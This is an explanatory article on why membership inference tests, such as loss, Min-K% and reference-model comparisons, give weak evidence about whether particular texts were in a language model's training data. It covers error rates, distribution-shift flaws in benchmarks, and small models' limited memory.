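# Why membership inference is weak evidence against small, heavily post-trained and very large language models

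## How membership inference works and what its scores mean

Membership inference tries to determine from a machine-learning model's behaviour whether a particular piece of data was in its training set. With large language models, the question usually comes from someone outside the company that built the model, such as a publisher who wants to know whether it was trained on their novels, or an auditor checking whether the exam questions behind a high score were in the training data. The developer's records would answer either question, but Shi, Ajith and colleagues observed in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) that developers had grown reluctant to disclose them. Tong, Sun and Nguyen still describe the datasets as largely opaque in *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (2026). Without those records, outsiders have to look for evidence in the model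 itself.

The strength of evidence from membership inference depends on the kind of model, because every test relies on the effect that training on one text had on the model's predictions. A small model can retain little about any one text, and a very large training run dilutes each text's effect. A highly capable model predicts even unfamiliar text well, and later rounds of training alter the predictions that the test measures.

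A *member* is a text that was in the tested model's training data, and a *non-member* is a text that was not. Most methods for telling the two apart follow what *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls a common blueprint. They compute one number from the model and the text, the *membership score*, and label the text a member if the score falls on one side of a cut-off, the *threshold*. Researchers call these methods "attacks", a term from privacy research, where learning that someone's record was in a medical dataset can reveal a diagnosis.

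The standard test of a membership inference method is a guessing game that Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) set out in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. Someone trains a model on a random sample from a population, then flips a coin. On heads the tester receives an item from the training sample, on tails a fresh item from the same population, and the tester must say which. Members and non-members come from the same source, so the tester can only tell them apart by using the model, and each item is equally likely to be either. In a real dispute, the two groups may come from different sources, and the share of members may not be half.

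With language, even the distinction between member and non-member is unclear. A text that nobody trained on may share long passages with texts in the corpus, and a lightly edited copy of a member no longer matches the original string, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) measured the overlap in the Pile, a public training corpus. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article held out of training also occurred in the training data.

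### What training optimises

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *pre-training*, the developer runs a very large corpus through the model. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to make the actual next token more probable. The result is the *base model*. *Post-training* then shapes its behaviour. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies the same next-token objective to example answers that the developer wants the model to imitate. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. In *reinforcement learning* (RL),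 the model generates answers, an automatic check or a second model grades them, and the procedure makes highly graded answers more probable. OLMo 2, a family of models with open training data, went through all of these stages, as well as a "mid-training" stage on selected high-quality text after pre-training. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) therefore used it in *OLMo-Detect*, a benchmark for membership tests.

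### The loss test

Pre-training raises the probability of the training text, so the obvious score is how probable the model finds a text now. The tester runs the text through the model, takes the probability of each token given the tokens before it, converts each probability to a negative logarithm and averages the results:

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

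A low loss means the text was easy to predict. The loss test flags a text as a member when its loss falls below a threshold. Many papers instead report *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the loss and ranks texts in the same order.

In an invented example, a model gives the five tokens of a sentence the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01, where the last token is an unusual word. The loss is 1.23. If training on the sentence had raised that word's probability to 0.10 and left the others unchanged, the loss would be 0.77, and a threshold of 1.0 would separate the two cases.

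Yeom and colleagues tied the success of such tests to *overfitting*, the gap between a model's average loss on fresh data and on its training data. They proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary, so the test works when the gap is wide, but a narrow gap does not rule out leakage. In language models the gap is often narrow. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a training loss only about 10% below its loss on new text, even after about 12 passes over the training data.

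Text can also have low loss for reasons unrelated to membership. GPT-2 gave high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to repeated phrases. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 200,000 passages, ranked them by perplexity and inspected 100 from near the top of the list. Only 9 were memorised training text. They then divided each passage's log-perplexity by its size after compression with the file-compression program zlib, which shrinks repetitive text a great deal. When they ranked passages by this ratio, 59 of 100 were memorised.

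### Min-K%

Shi, Ajith and colleagues proposed a different fix, Min-K% Prob. They hypothesized that an unseen text will usually contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, whereas training will have raised the probabilities of such words in a member. The tester computes the probability of every token as before, but averages the logarithms of only the K% with the lowest probabilities. A high average suggests membership. The researchers chose K = 20 after trying values from 10 to 50 on separate validation data.

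In the five-token sentence, the lowest 20% is the single odd word. Training moves the Min-K% score from −4.61 to −2.30, five times as far as it moves the loss. But the score depends on only a few tokens. A surname or a part number can stay improbable after training, and a bland text may have had no improbable words before training.

### Comparison with a reference model

Both scores confuse a familiar text with an easy one. A *reference model*, meaning a comparable model that did not train on the text, gives an estimate of how easy the text is anyway. In the simplest version the tester subtracts one loss from the other:

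$$\text{score}(x) = \text{loss}_{\text{target}}(x) - \text{loss}_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

If the reference model gives the five-token sentence a loss of 1.23 and the target gives it 0.77, the score is −0.46, which points to membership. A standard legal notice might have a loss of 0.3 under both models. Its score would then be zero, so its low loss under the target would no longer be treated as evidence that the developer trained on it.

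One reference model gives only one estimate of what the loss would have been. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which uses many reference models. The tester trains them in the same way as the target, half with the disputed item and half without it. Each half produces a spread of values for that item, and the tester fits a bell curve to each spread, so the comparison is specific to the item. The score is the height of the "trained with" curve at the target's value, divided by the height of the "trained without" curve at the same value. A variant that needs less computation trains only the models without the item and measures how unusual the target's value would be among them.

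Training reference models is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used 128 reference models for each attack and trained more than 4,000 in all, none much above a billion parameters. An outsider cannot repeat that for a commercial model, because they lack the money and the developer has not published the data needed to build the training sets. Outsiders usually use an existing model as the reference instead, but Duan and colleagues tried several and found that most performed poorly. A good reference model should be trained on the same kind of data as the target but not on the disputed text, and such a model is hard to find because developers all collect the public web and end up with overlapping corpora.

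### What the tester needs access to

The loss test, Min-K% and the reference comparison all need the probability that the target model assigns to every token in a text the tester supplies, which researchers call grey-box access. The reference comparison also needs a second model or the means to train a few hundred. None of the tests strictly requires the target's weights, but published weights make testing easier because anyone with suitable hardware can compute the probabilities.

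Commercial models are harder to test because their interfaces return few or no log-probabilities. The interface in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) returned them only for tokens that the model wrote, not for existing text such as a novel. Newer systems often return none. A developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error that OpenAI's service gives for GPT-5-series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Anthropic's documentation for its OpenAI-compatible interface lists the setting as ignored. On Google's forum, the user J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. Forum posts are weak evidence and companies can change their interfaces, but a rights holder testing one of these models should expect to have only its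 text output. None of the three scores can be computed from that, which leaves methods such as asking the model to pick the original passage from among paraphrases.

### Error rates and AUROC

Two numbers describe a test at a given threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of members the test correctly flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. A more lenient threshold flags more members but also more non-members.

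To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the *AUROC*, or AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0. In the tests by Shi, Ajith and colleagues, Min-K% averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67, but the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were about events in 2023. Duan and colleagues suspect that this difference in date explains much of these methods' success. *OLMo-Detect* removes most such differences by matching members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where it can. In its tests, perplexity averaged 0.65 and Min-K% 0.66 across four model sizes. The old zlib correction did best of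 the 15 methods that needed no labelled examples, at 0.68.

Whether a figure like 0.68 is usable evidence depends on where along the curve the test succeeds. The figure is an average that includes thresholds at which the test flags half of all non-members, which no court would want. Carlini, Chien and colleagues showed how misleading the average can be, using an image classifier. On an even mix of members and non-members, the loss test was right about 60% of the time, but at a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.1% of non-members, it caught 0% of members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the test rated most likely to be members, it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

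At the other extreme, the 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members. The loss test was good at ruling out membership but useless for confirming it, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that most scores that use one threshold for all items have the same asymmetry. The test may not rule out membership as well for language models. The image classifier had learned to label every training image correctly, so a high loss was unusual for a member. When a language model passes over its corpus roughly once, many members remain almost as hard to predict as they were before training.

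For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Methods with similar average accuracy can differ widely on this measure. On the image task, LiRA was correct 63.8% of the time, only about four points better than the loss test, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate it identified 8.4% of members while the loss test identified none.

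If member and non-member scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.68 would catch about 16% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, and fewer than 1% at a rate of 0.1%. Real scores need not follow bell curves, and the image classifier shows that a real test can do worse.

### How much a result should move an opinion

The *likelihood ratio* connects a test's error rates, which describe its results over many texts, to a dispute about one novel or archive. It is the probability of a test result if the text was a member divided by the probability of that result if it was not. For a positive result, this is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. For a negative result, it is the share of members the test misses divided by the share of non-members it correctly classifies. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information about membership.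 Multiplying the odds of membership before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it.

In an invented example, Test A flags 60% of members and 5% of non-members, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12, and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 40/95, or about 0.42. Test B, also invented, flags 5% of non-members too, but only 6% of members.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
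| Members flagged | 60% | 6% |
| Non-members flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive | 12 | 1.2 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Chance of membership after a positive, from even odds | 92% | 55% |
| Chance of membership after a negative, from even odds | 30% | just under 50% |

An advocate could truthfully say that both tests have a 5% false-positive rate. The percentages in the last two rows also depend on how likely membership was before the test. If the other evidence had put that probability at 10%, a positive from Test A would raise it to about 57%, and a positive from Test B to about 12%. The ratio doesn't depend on this earlier probability, but it holds only if someone has measured both error rates on texts like the one in dispute. In practice, the false-positive rate is seldom measured on such texts.

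A positive can have a high ratio even when a test catches very few members, as long as the test flags a far smaller share of non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues ran LiRA on a small GPT-2 model that they had trained for 20 passes over about half a million sentences, and it caught 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A positive from that test has a ratio of 14, slightly better than Test A's, while a negative has a ratio of about 0.99 and is almost no evidence either way. A positive from the hypothetical bell-curve test with an AUROC of 0.68 is weaker evidence. At a 5% false-positive rate, its ratio is about 3.3, which raises a 50% probability of membership to 76%, while a negative lowers that probability only to 47%.

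Test B is weak evidence either way, because it flags members only slightly more often than non-members. If a text had a 50% chance of being in the training data before the test, a publisher's positive result in court would raise that chance to 55%, and a developer's negative result would lower it by less than one percentage point.

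## Why a positive result needs a known false-positive rate

The hypothetical Test A catches 60% of members, and a positive result raised the chance of membership from 50% to 92% only because its false-positive rate was 5%. If the test flagged 30% of texts that resemble the disputed novel but were not in the training data, the same result would raise the chance only to 67%. If it flagged 60% of them, the chance would stay at 50%. The rights holder would see the same score in all three cases, so the score alone would not show which false-positive rate applied.

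*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that for a commercial model, nobody outside the company can find out which case applies. The paper is about *training-data proofs*, evidence meant to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on particular data.

### The argument

A low loss on a novel points to training only if a model that had not trained on the novel would be unlikely to show it. To say exactly what "had not trained" means, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the developer has collected a training set containing the novel and flips a coin just before training. On heads the developer removes the novel, and on tails it stays in. The claimant has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unusual if the coin had come up heads. The false-positive rate is therefore

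$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[\text{the test flags } x \text{ as a member of } f\text{'s training data}\big]$$

where $x$ is the novel, $D$ is the training set, and $f$ is a model trained on everything in $D$ except $x$. The text stays fixed and the model varies, because two training runs on the same data still produce slightly different models.

Measuring this rate requires models trained without the text. A researcher who controls the training can produce them, as LiRA does with its reference models, and count how often the test still flags the text. A claimant facing a commercial developer can't, because the training set and usually the training procedure are secret. Even if the claimant had both, training the models would be prohibitively expensive. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, a figure that *Membership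 Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) cites to make the same point.

So the claimant does not know the false-positive rate, and the developer can always answer that the novel would have been easy for the model to predict even without training on it. Zhang and colleagues apply this conclusion to every membership inference method, including future ones, because a better score does not supply the missing models. They argue that the claimant cannot show the false-positive rate to be low, not that it is high. They accept membership inference where the tester controls the training, or where someone will check each flagged text by other means.

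### Non-members from somewhere else

Most researchers who test commercial models instead run the test on texts that the model cannot have trained on and use the share flagged as their estimate of the false-positive rate. This keeps the model fixed and varies the text, so it measures a different quantity from the one in the formula.

Zhang and colleagues show that a test's false-positive rate on one text can differ greatly from the rate measured on other texts. Suppose that models trained without a particular novel have a loss of 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that flags losses below 0.5 will wrongly flag the novel for half of these models, but its false-positive rate measured on the other texts will be zero.

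That example is contrived, and a comparison across texts can be valid if the disputed text is interchangeable with the non-members. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) builds this assumption into its test, whose null hypothesis is that the disputed text is a matched non-member. A test with reference models instead needs the models to be interchangeable. In practice, it is hard to find non-members that match the disputed text.

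The usual source of non-members is text published after the model's training cutoff, the date when the developer says its training data ends. This text was almost certainly not in the training data, but it also mentions later events and people and uses words that have since become popular. Researchers call such a difference between members and non-members a *distribution shift*. A model trained on data up to 2022 will tend to predict an article about 2023 less well than one about 2016, whether or not it trained on the 2016 article.

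Dates alone can identify many of the members in WikiMIA, the set of older and newer Wikipedia passages on which Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested Min-K%. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) wrote a rule that extracts every date in a passage and calls the passage a member if the latest one falls before 2023. The rule caught 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, which did use a model. As a yes-or-no classifier, the date rule has an AUROC of about 0.74, slightly above the 0.72 that Min-K% averaged on this kind of data.

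Suppose a publisher used such a rule to test whether an article from 2016 was in the training data. The rule's apparent likelihood ratio would be 52.3/5, or about 10, enough to raise an even chance of membership to 91%. But the article is already known to be old, and the rule flags old articles equally often whether or not the developer trained on them, so its real likelihood ratio for membership is 1. A loss test that responds mostly to dates has the same defect, which is harder to notice because the test does use the model's outputs.

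For each of eight published benchmarks, Das and colleagues built a *blind baseline*, their term for a classifier that uses only the texts and not the model. Such a classifier could do no better than guessing if members and non-members came from the same source. It beat the best reported attack on all eight benchmarks. Most of the baselines were very simple, such as a *bag-of-words* classifier, which uses the words in a text and ignores their order.

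| Benchmark | Measure | Best reported attack | Blind baseline | What helps tell the groups apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% | Years in the text |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.88 | 0.91 | Contractions such as "didn't" |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years in the citations |
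| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% | Template text added by the site |

The Gutenberg set has this problem even though it was designed to avoid it. All the books date from 1850 to 1910, and members and non-members were selected only by when Project Gutenberg, a free online library, added them. But the site had changed its template in the meantime, for instance from links ending in .htm to .html. When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, their baseline still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of each book and still reached an AUROC of 0.89 with a bag of words. One of the words that helped distinguish members from non-members was the old spelling "mediæval".

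Meeus and colleagues attribute these failures to evaluation sets assembled *post hoc*. After a model's release, researchers guessed which text the developer had probably used, then looked for similar text that it had not. At least ten new attacks had relied on such sets. If one attack outperforms another on them, it may be better at detecting training data or only better at detecting dates, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. On a random split of the Pile, the same kinds of attack had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.54 against a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

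WikiMIA-24, published in 2025, still separates members from non-members by date, keeping the members from before 2017 and moving the non-members to after 2024. Shi and colleagues, who built OLMo-Detect, also made a version of it with deliberately mismatched members and non-members. AUROCs for the same models differed by up to 0.42 between the two versions.

Style can have the same effect as dates. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, ran the loss test on twelve famous lines, such as the openings of well-known novels, using the smallest OLMo 2 model. The AUROC was 0.83 against copies of the lines with a word or two changed, and 0.94 against plain modern sentences written for the study. With only twelve lines, the difference could be due to chance, but a claimant could get this kind of gain just by choosing a convenient comparison group.

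### Random splits from open developers

The cleanest fix is to split the corpus at random before training and hold one part back. The Pile comes with such a split. Das and colleagues recommend using it, along with DataComp-LM, a collection of web text whose makers trained models on random subsets of it. On seven parts of the Pile, Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55, which is near chance, so the shift is essentially gone.

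Held-out texts can still overlap with the training data, and removing the ones that do can bring the shift back. For one version of their benchmark, Duan and colleagues discarded every non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. Meeus and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier could then separate the groups with an AUROC of 0.73 for arXiv papers and 0.86 for GitHub code, because the remaining non-members were unusual. Shi and colleagues filtered first and then chose members to match the remaining non-members, which brought the average AUROC of their blind baseline down to 0.50. A fair comparison is therefore possible with an open corpus.

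But an error rate measured on an open model applies only to that model and that kind of text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a low false-positive rate on a model such as Pythia does not guarantee a low rate on ChatGPT, which has different data and a different training procedure. When a developer publishes its training data, a claimant can search it for the disputed text, so the error rate is best known for the models where the test is least needed.

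### Retraining part of a model

An experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on the premise that nobody can produce a comparison model not trained on the documents in question. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to add to the training data. They then re-ran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with the chosen documents inserted. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 2, had published a run that used the same data in the same order without the insertions, and that run served as the comparison model.

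The experiment makes the contrived example of the unlucky training run look less worrying, because the order of the data mattered little, at least in this model. The institute had also published a run with the data in a different random order, and it was almost as good a reference as the exact twin. On text that neither run had been given in the experiment, the two differed in loss by only 0.0001 per token on average, with a spread that was small compared with the variation between documents.

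Most of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, and training on them made *other* arXiv papers easier to predict. The re-trained model's loss was 0.042 per token lower on arXiv papers that neither model had trained on. Inserting a paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. Anyone who compared arXiv papers with non-members from another source would therefore mistake training on similar papers for training on the papers being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers they had never inserted with posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

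With properly matched non-members, the researchers could set the false-positive rate at 1%. At that threshold, comparison with the twin identified 3.8% of members. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.8, which raises an even chance of membership to 79%. Retraining fills the gap in the argument, at least for this stage, but it gives only modest evidence about a single document. The researchers could not afford to repeat the 4-trillion-token pre-training. They also relied on published data, data order and checkpoints, none of which a claimant has for a commercial model.

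### Narrow windows and placebo dates

A claimant limited to dated texts can at least choose dates close together. Meeus and colleagues borrowed this idea from economics, where researchers compare people just above and just below an eligibility limit. They compared arXiv papers from February 2023, the last month in the training data of the open model OpenLLaMA, with papers from March. The bag-of-words AUROC fell to 0.53, and the attacks also fell close to chance.

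Das and colleagues found that word use differed even between papers written one month apart. March papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline. A blind rule based on words typical of February caught 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best attack caught 2.5%.

The larger limitation is that a narrow window only helps with texts published near the cutoff, so it can't help with a novel from 2005. The cutoff may also be unreliable. If a developer copied a website a year before the official date, none of that site's supposed members from the final months were in the data. OpenAI has acknowledged that some training data can postdate the official cutoff, and Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) found in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* that two of the books they had classed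 as unseen were contaminated.

A *placebo cutoff* checks whether gradual change in language could explain a positive result. The claimant picks a date at which nothing happened to the training data, such as one well after the real cutoff, and repeats the comparison on texts from before and after it. If the test separates these groups too, a difference in dates alone can produce the result. If it does not, gradual change becomes a less likely explanation.

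Even if a placebo date shows no effect, shift can still explain a positive result, because part of the shift can occur at the real cutoff. A corpus that ends in July 2020 contains many texts that discuss the same events and problems as a paper from that June, and far fewer that resemble a paper from 2023. Duan and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. Held-out arXiv papers from the period the Pile covers shared 39.3% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. The figure was 22.7% for papers from August 2020, just after the cutoff, and 20.5% for papers from June 2023. The large drop is between the held-out papers and the August papers, and the model had trained on neither. The held-out papers span many earlier years, so the drop is not a one-month effect. But a placebo date between August 2020 and June 2023 would still miss it, because the overlap was almost the same at both dates.

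### Label shuffling

In a study of two dozen books, a few odd scores can produce a high AUROC by chance. To check for this, the researcher keeps every score, randomly reassigns the labels "possible member" and "non-member" several thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled labels give an AUROC at least as high as the real ones. If they almost never do, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

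But the procedure only shows that the two groups have different scores, and a distribution shift alone can make them differ. If the date rule from WikiMIA were applied to 100 old and 100 new articles, it would flag about 52 of the old ones and 5 of the new ones. Fewer than one shuffle in a billion would produce so large a gap, so the p-value would be below one in a billion even though the rule doesn't use a model's output.

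Shuffling only within groups of similar texts is better. Nik Khah compared OLMo 2 with Pythia on 747 sentences from six novels, testing whether each model had a lower loss on a sentence when its own corpus held more copies. For the models of about 7 billion parameters, the correlation between extra copies and loss was −0.94 across the six novels as wholes, but only −0.08 among sentences from the same novel. The smaller correlation passed the shuffling test, so the trace of memory was probably real, but differences between the books accounted for nearly all of the apparent effect. Shuffling within groups corrects only for the groupings that a researcher thinks to check.

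### Unpublished drafts

One reply avoids dates by comparing an author's published text with earlier drafts that were kept private. If a model predicts the published version much better than the drafts, it may have trained on the published version. Maini and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison in their work on dataset inference, which tests whole collections.

The method needs no retraining if the author draws the published version at random from $N$ equally eligible versions and nothing in the model's training depends on which one was drawn. For a model that did not train on the text, the published version is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking by loss, so the chance that it lands among the top $k$ is at most $k/N$. With 100 versions, the probability of a false first place is at most 1%, however the developer trained the model.

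Real drafts do not meet the first condition, because writers publish the version they think is best. Nik Khah tested the effect of a single word using 92 pairs, each containing an original sentence from a novel and a version with one word replaced by a near-synonym. At every model size, the original was easier to predict in at least 92% of pairs, typically by 0.4 in loss per token. Within the noise, the gap was the same whether the training data contained one copy of the original or a hundred, so it came mostly from the better word. A membership test that compared each original with its edited version would have scored above 0.9 and appeared to detect training very well.

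Zhang and colleagues focus most on the second condition, that nothing in training depends on the choice. They imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random, so the book could just as easily have been called *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. A developer then removes every excerpt of the novel from its training data. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan fiction about the published book. A fair comparison would need a model trained on a second internet in which all of that material was about Leo Osborne.

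Harry Potter is an extreme example. Other texts quote and discuss an obscure technical manual far less, so its drafts may be informative. Its author would still have to show that the final edit had not made the prose more predictable. Random strings planted in a text before publication can satisfy both conditions, which is why Zhang and colleagues accept them as sound evidence.

For any closed model, regardless of its size or how much post-training it had, the false-positive rate is unknown, and so is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. For certain kinds of model, the test has further weaknesses. Some reduce the numerator, which is the share of members the test can detect, and others raise the false-positive rate that the claimant already could not measure.

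## Small models: too little memory per training text

A test can catch a smaller share of members when the model is small, because a small model can store little about any one text in a large corpus. A model's *capacity* is the most information, in bits, that it can store about specific training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* and then worked out how much training data makes the loss test fail.

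### Measuring capacity with random strings

A model can predict a training text well for two reasons. It may have learned general patterns, such as grammar and common facts, that help with any text of that kind. It may also have stored something about the text itself. Morris and colleagues call these *generalisation* and *unintended memorisation*. Only unintended memorisation separates members from non-members.

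They tell the two apart by treating models as compression programs. A model that gives a text probability $p$ can compress that text to $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. The memorised part is the number of bits the trained model saves over a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language. If a paragraph takes 400 bits with the reference model and 390 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 10 bits of it. This is the same reference comparison as before, summed over the tokens instead of averaged.

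With ordinary text, the measured amount of memorization depends on how good the reference model is. Random strings remove that dependence because they contain no patterns to learn. Suppose each string has 64 symbols drawn at random from an alphabet of 32. Each symbol takes 5 bits to encode, so a model that predicts every symbol in a string with certainty must have stored all 320 bits.

Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of random strings. The total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. For GPT-style models, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). A later version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate. A model with a billion parameters can therefore store about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, of information about specific training data.

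On real text, the models memorised until they were full. As the dataset grew past that point, memorisation fell and prediction of new text improved quickly. One explanation from Morris and colleagues is that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to save space by sharing information between texts. This shared information also helps the model predict non-members, so a membership test can't use it to distinguish them from members.

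### How much data makes the loss test fail

The researchers also ran the loss test on models they had trained on web text. The non-members were passages from the same collection that the models had not been trained on. They scored the test with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are members with the share of members that the test flags. In their set-up, guessing gives an F1 of 0.5.

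The score fell along an S-shaped curve as the dataset grew, and they fitted a formula to it:

$$F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + 1.34\,\sigma\big(-0.034\,(r - 33.14)\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{dataset size}}{\text{capacity}}$$

The 2025 preprint prints the ratio inverted, as capacity over dataset size. With the fitted constants, that version would give an F1 of about 1 for an infinitely large dataset, whereas the researchers report that the score falls towards 0.5. Dataset size over capacity also fits their test cases, since F1 scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 would require an $r$ of about 12, 48 and 107, and the datasets they built to produce those scores have almost exactly these proportions. The value of $r$ depends on how one counts the data, so tokens per parameter are easier to compare between models.

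To check the formula, Morris and colleagues chose a target score, solved for the dataset size and trained new models on that much text. The tokens per parameter in the table are based on sequences of 64 tokens, the length they used.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 95% | 95.9% |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 75% | 71.1% |
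| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 7.0 | 55% | 54.6% |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 95% | 98.0% |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 75% | 65.7% |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7.0 | 55% | 53.4% |

The predictions were accurate at both ends and too high in the middle, by four points for the larger model and nine for the smaller. But the overall pattern was the same for both models, even though one is more than 12 times the size of the other. The loss test was nearly perfect with less than one token per parameter and close to guessing with seven.

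Developers now train small models on far more than seven tokens per parameter. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) lists 4 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 1B and about 9 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, or thousands per parameter. Morris and colleagues calculate 0.5 at just a hundred tokens per parameter with their formula and conclude that statistically significant loss-based inference is impossible for such models.

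In their randomised experiment with OLMo 2 1B, Banaei and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.519 from the loss test and 0.527 from Min-K%. The best test that needed no reference model reached 0.566. With about 4,800 documents in each group, even these small margins above chance can exceed sampling error. But the tests are still useless for deciding whether a single document was in the training data, since none of them caught more than 1.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

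The formula is also based on limited evidence, because Morris and colleagues fitted it to one simple test on short passages, with no model above 1.6 billion parameters. F1 measures the test's performance on the average text, so it gives little information about a text that occurs hundreds of times in the corpus.

### One corpus, three models

Suppose a developer trains models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. If each model divided its whole capacity evenly over the corpus, the shares would be as follows.

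| Parameters | Capacity | Tokens per parameter | Bits per token | Bits per 100-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.6 billion bits (0.45 GB) | 15,000 | 0.00024 | 0.024 |
| 8 billion | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 GB) | 1,875 | 0.0019 | 0.19 |
| 70 billion | 252 billion bits (31.5 GB) | 214 | 0.017 | 1.7 |

The smallest model has about one bit of memory for every 42 passages. Even the largest has less than two bits per passage, which is not enough to store one random letter.

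One bit corresponds to about 0.69 on the loss scale, so the smallest model's share would lower the loss on a member by about 0.00017 per token. Changing the order of the data moves the loss by more than that. The difference in loss between Banaei and colleagues' two reference runs of OLMo 2 1B had a standard deviation of 0.0075 per token, about 45 times that drop.

### Some texts take much more than their share

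Models don't divide their memory evenly across their training text. Inserting a document once into the mid-training data of OLMo 2 1B lowered the document's loss by an average of 0.022 nats (about 0.032 bits) per token, relative to its held-out partner. If all 4 trillion tokens of pre-training had left traces that large, the traces would total nearly 130 billion bits. That is more than 20 times what a model of this size can hold, so most of the pre-training text must have left much smaller traces.

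Small models retain little of each training text partly because later training overwrites the traces of earlier text. Banaei and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 1,000 updates, which let them follow each inserted document's trace through the rest of mid-training. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, about 20,000 updates later.

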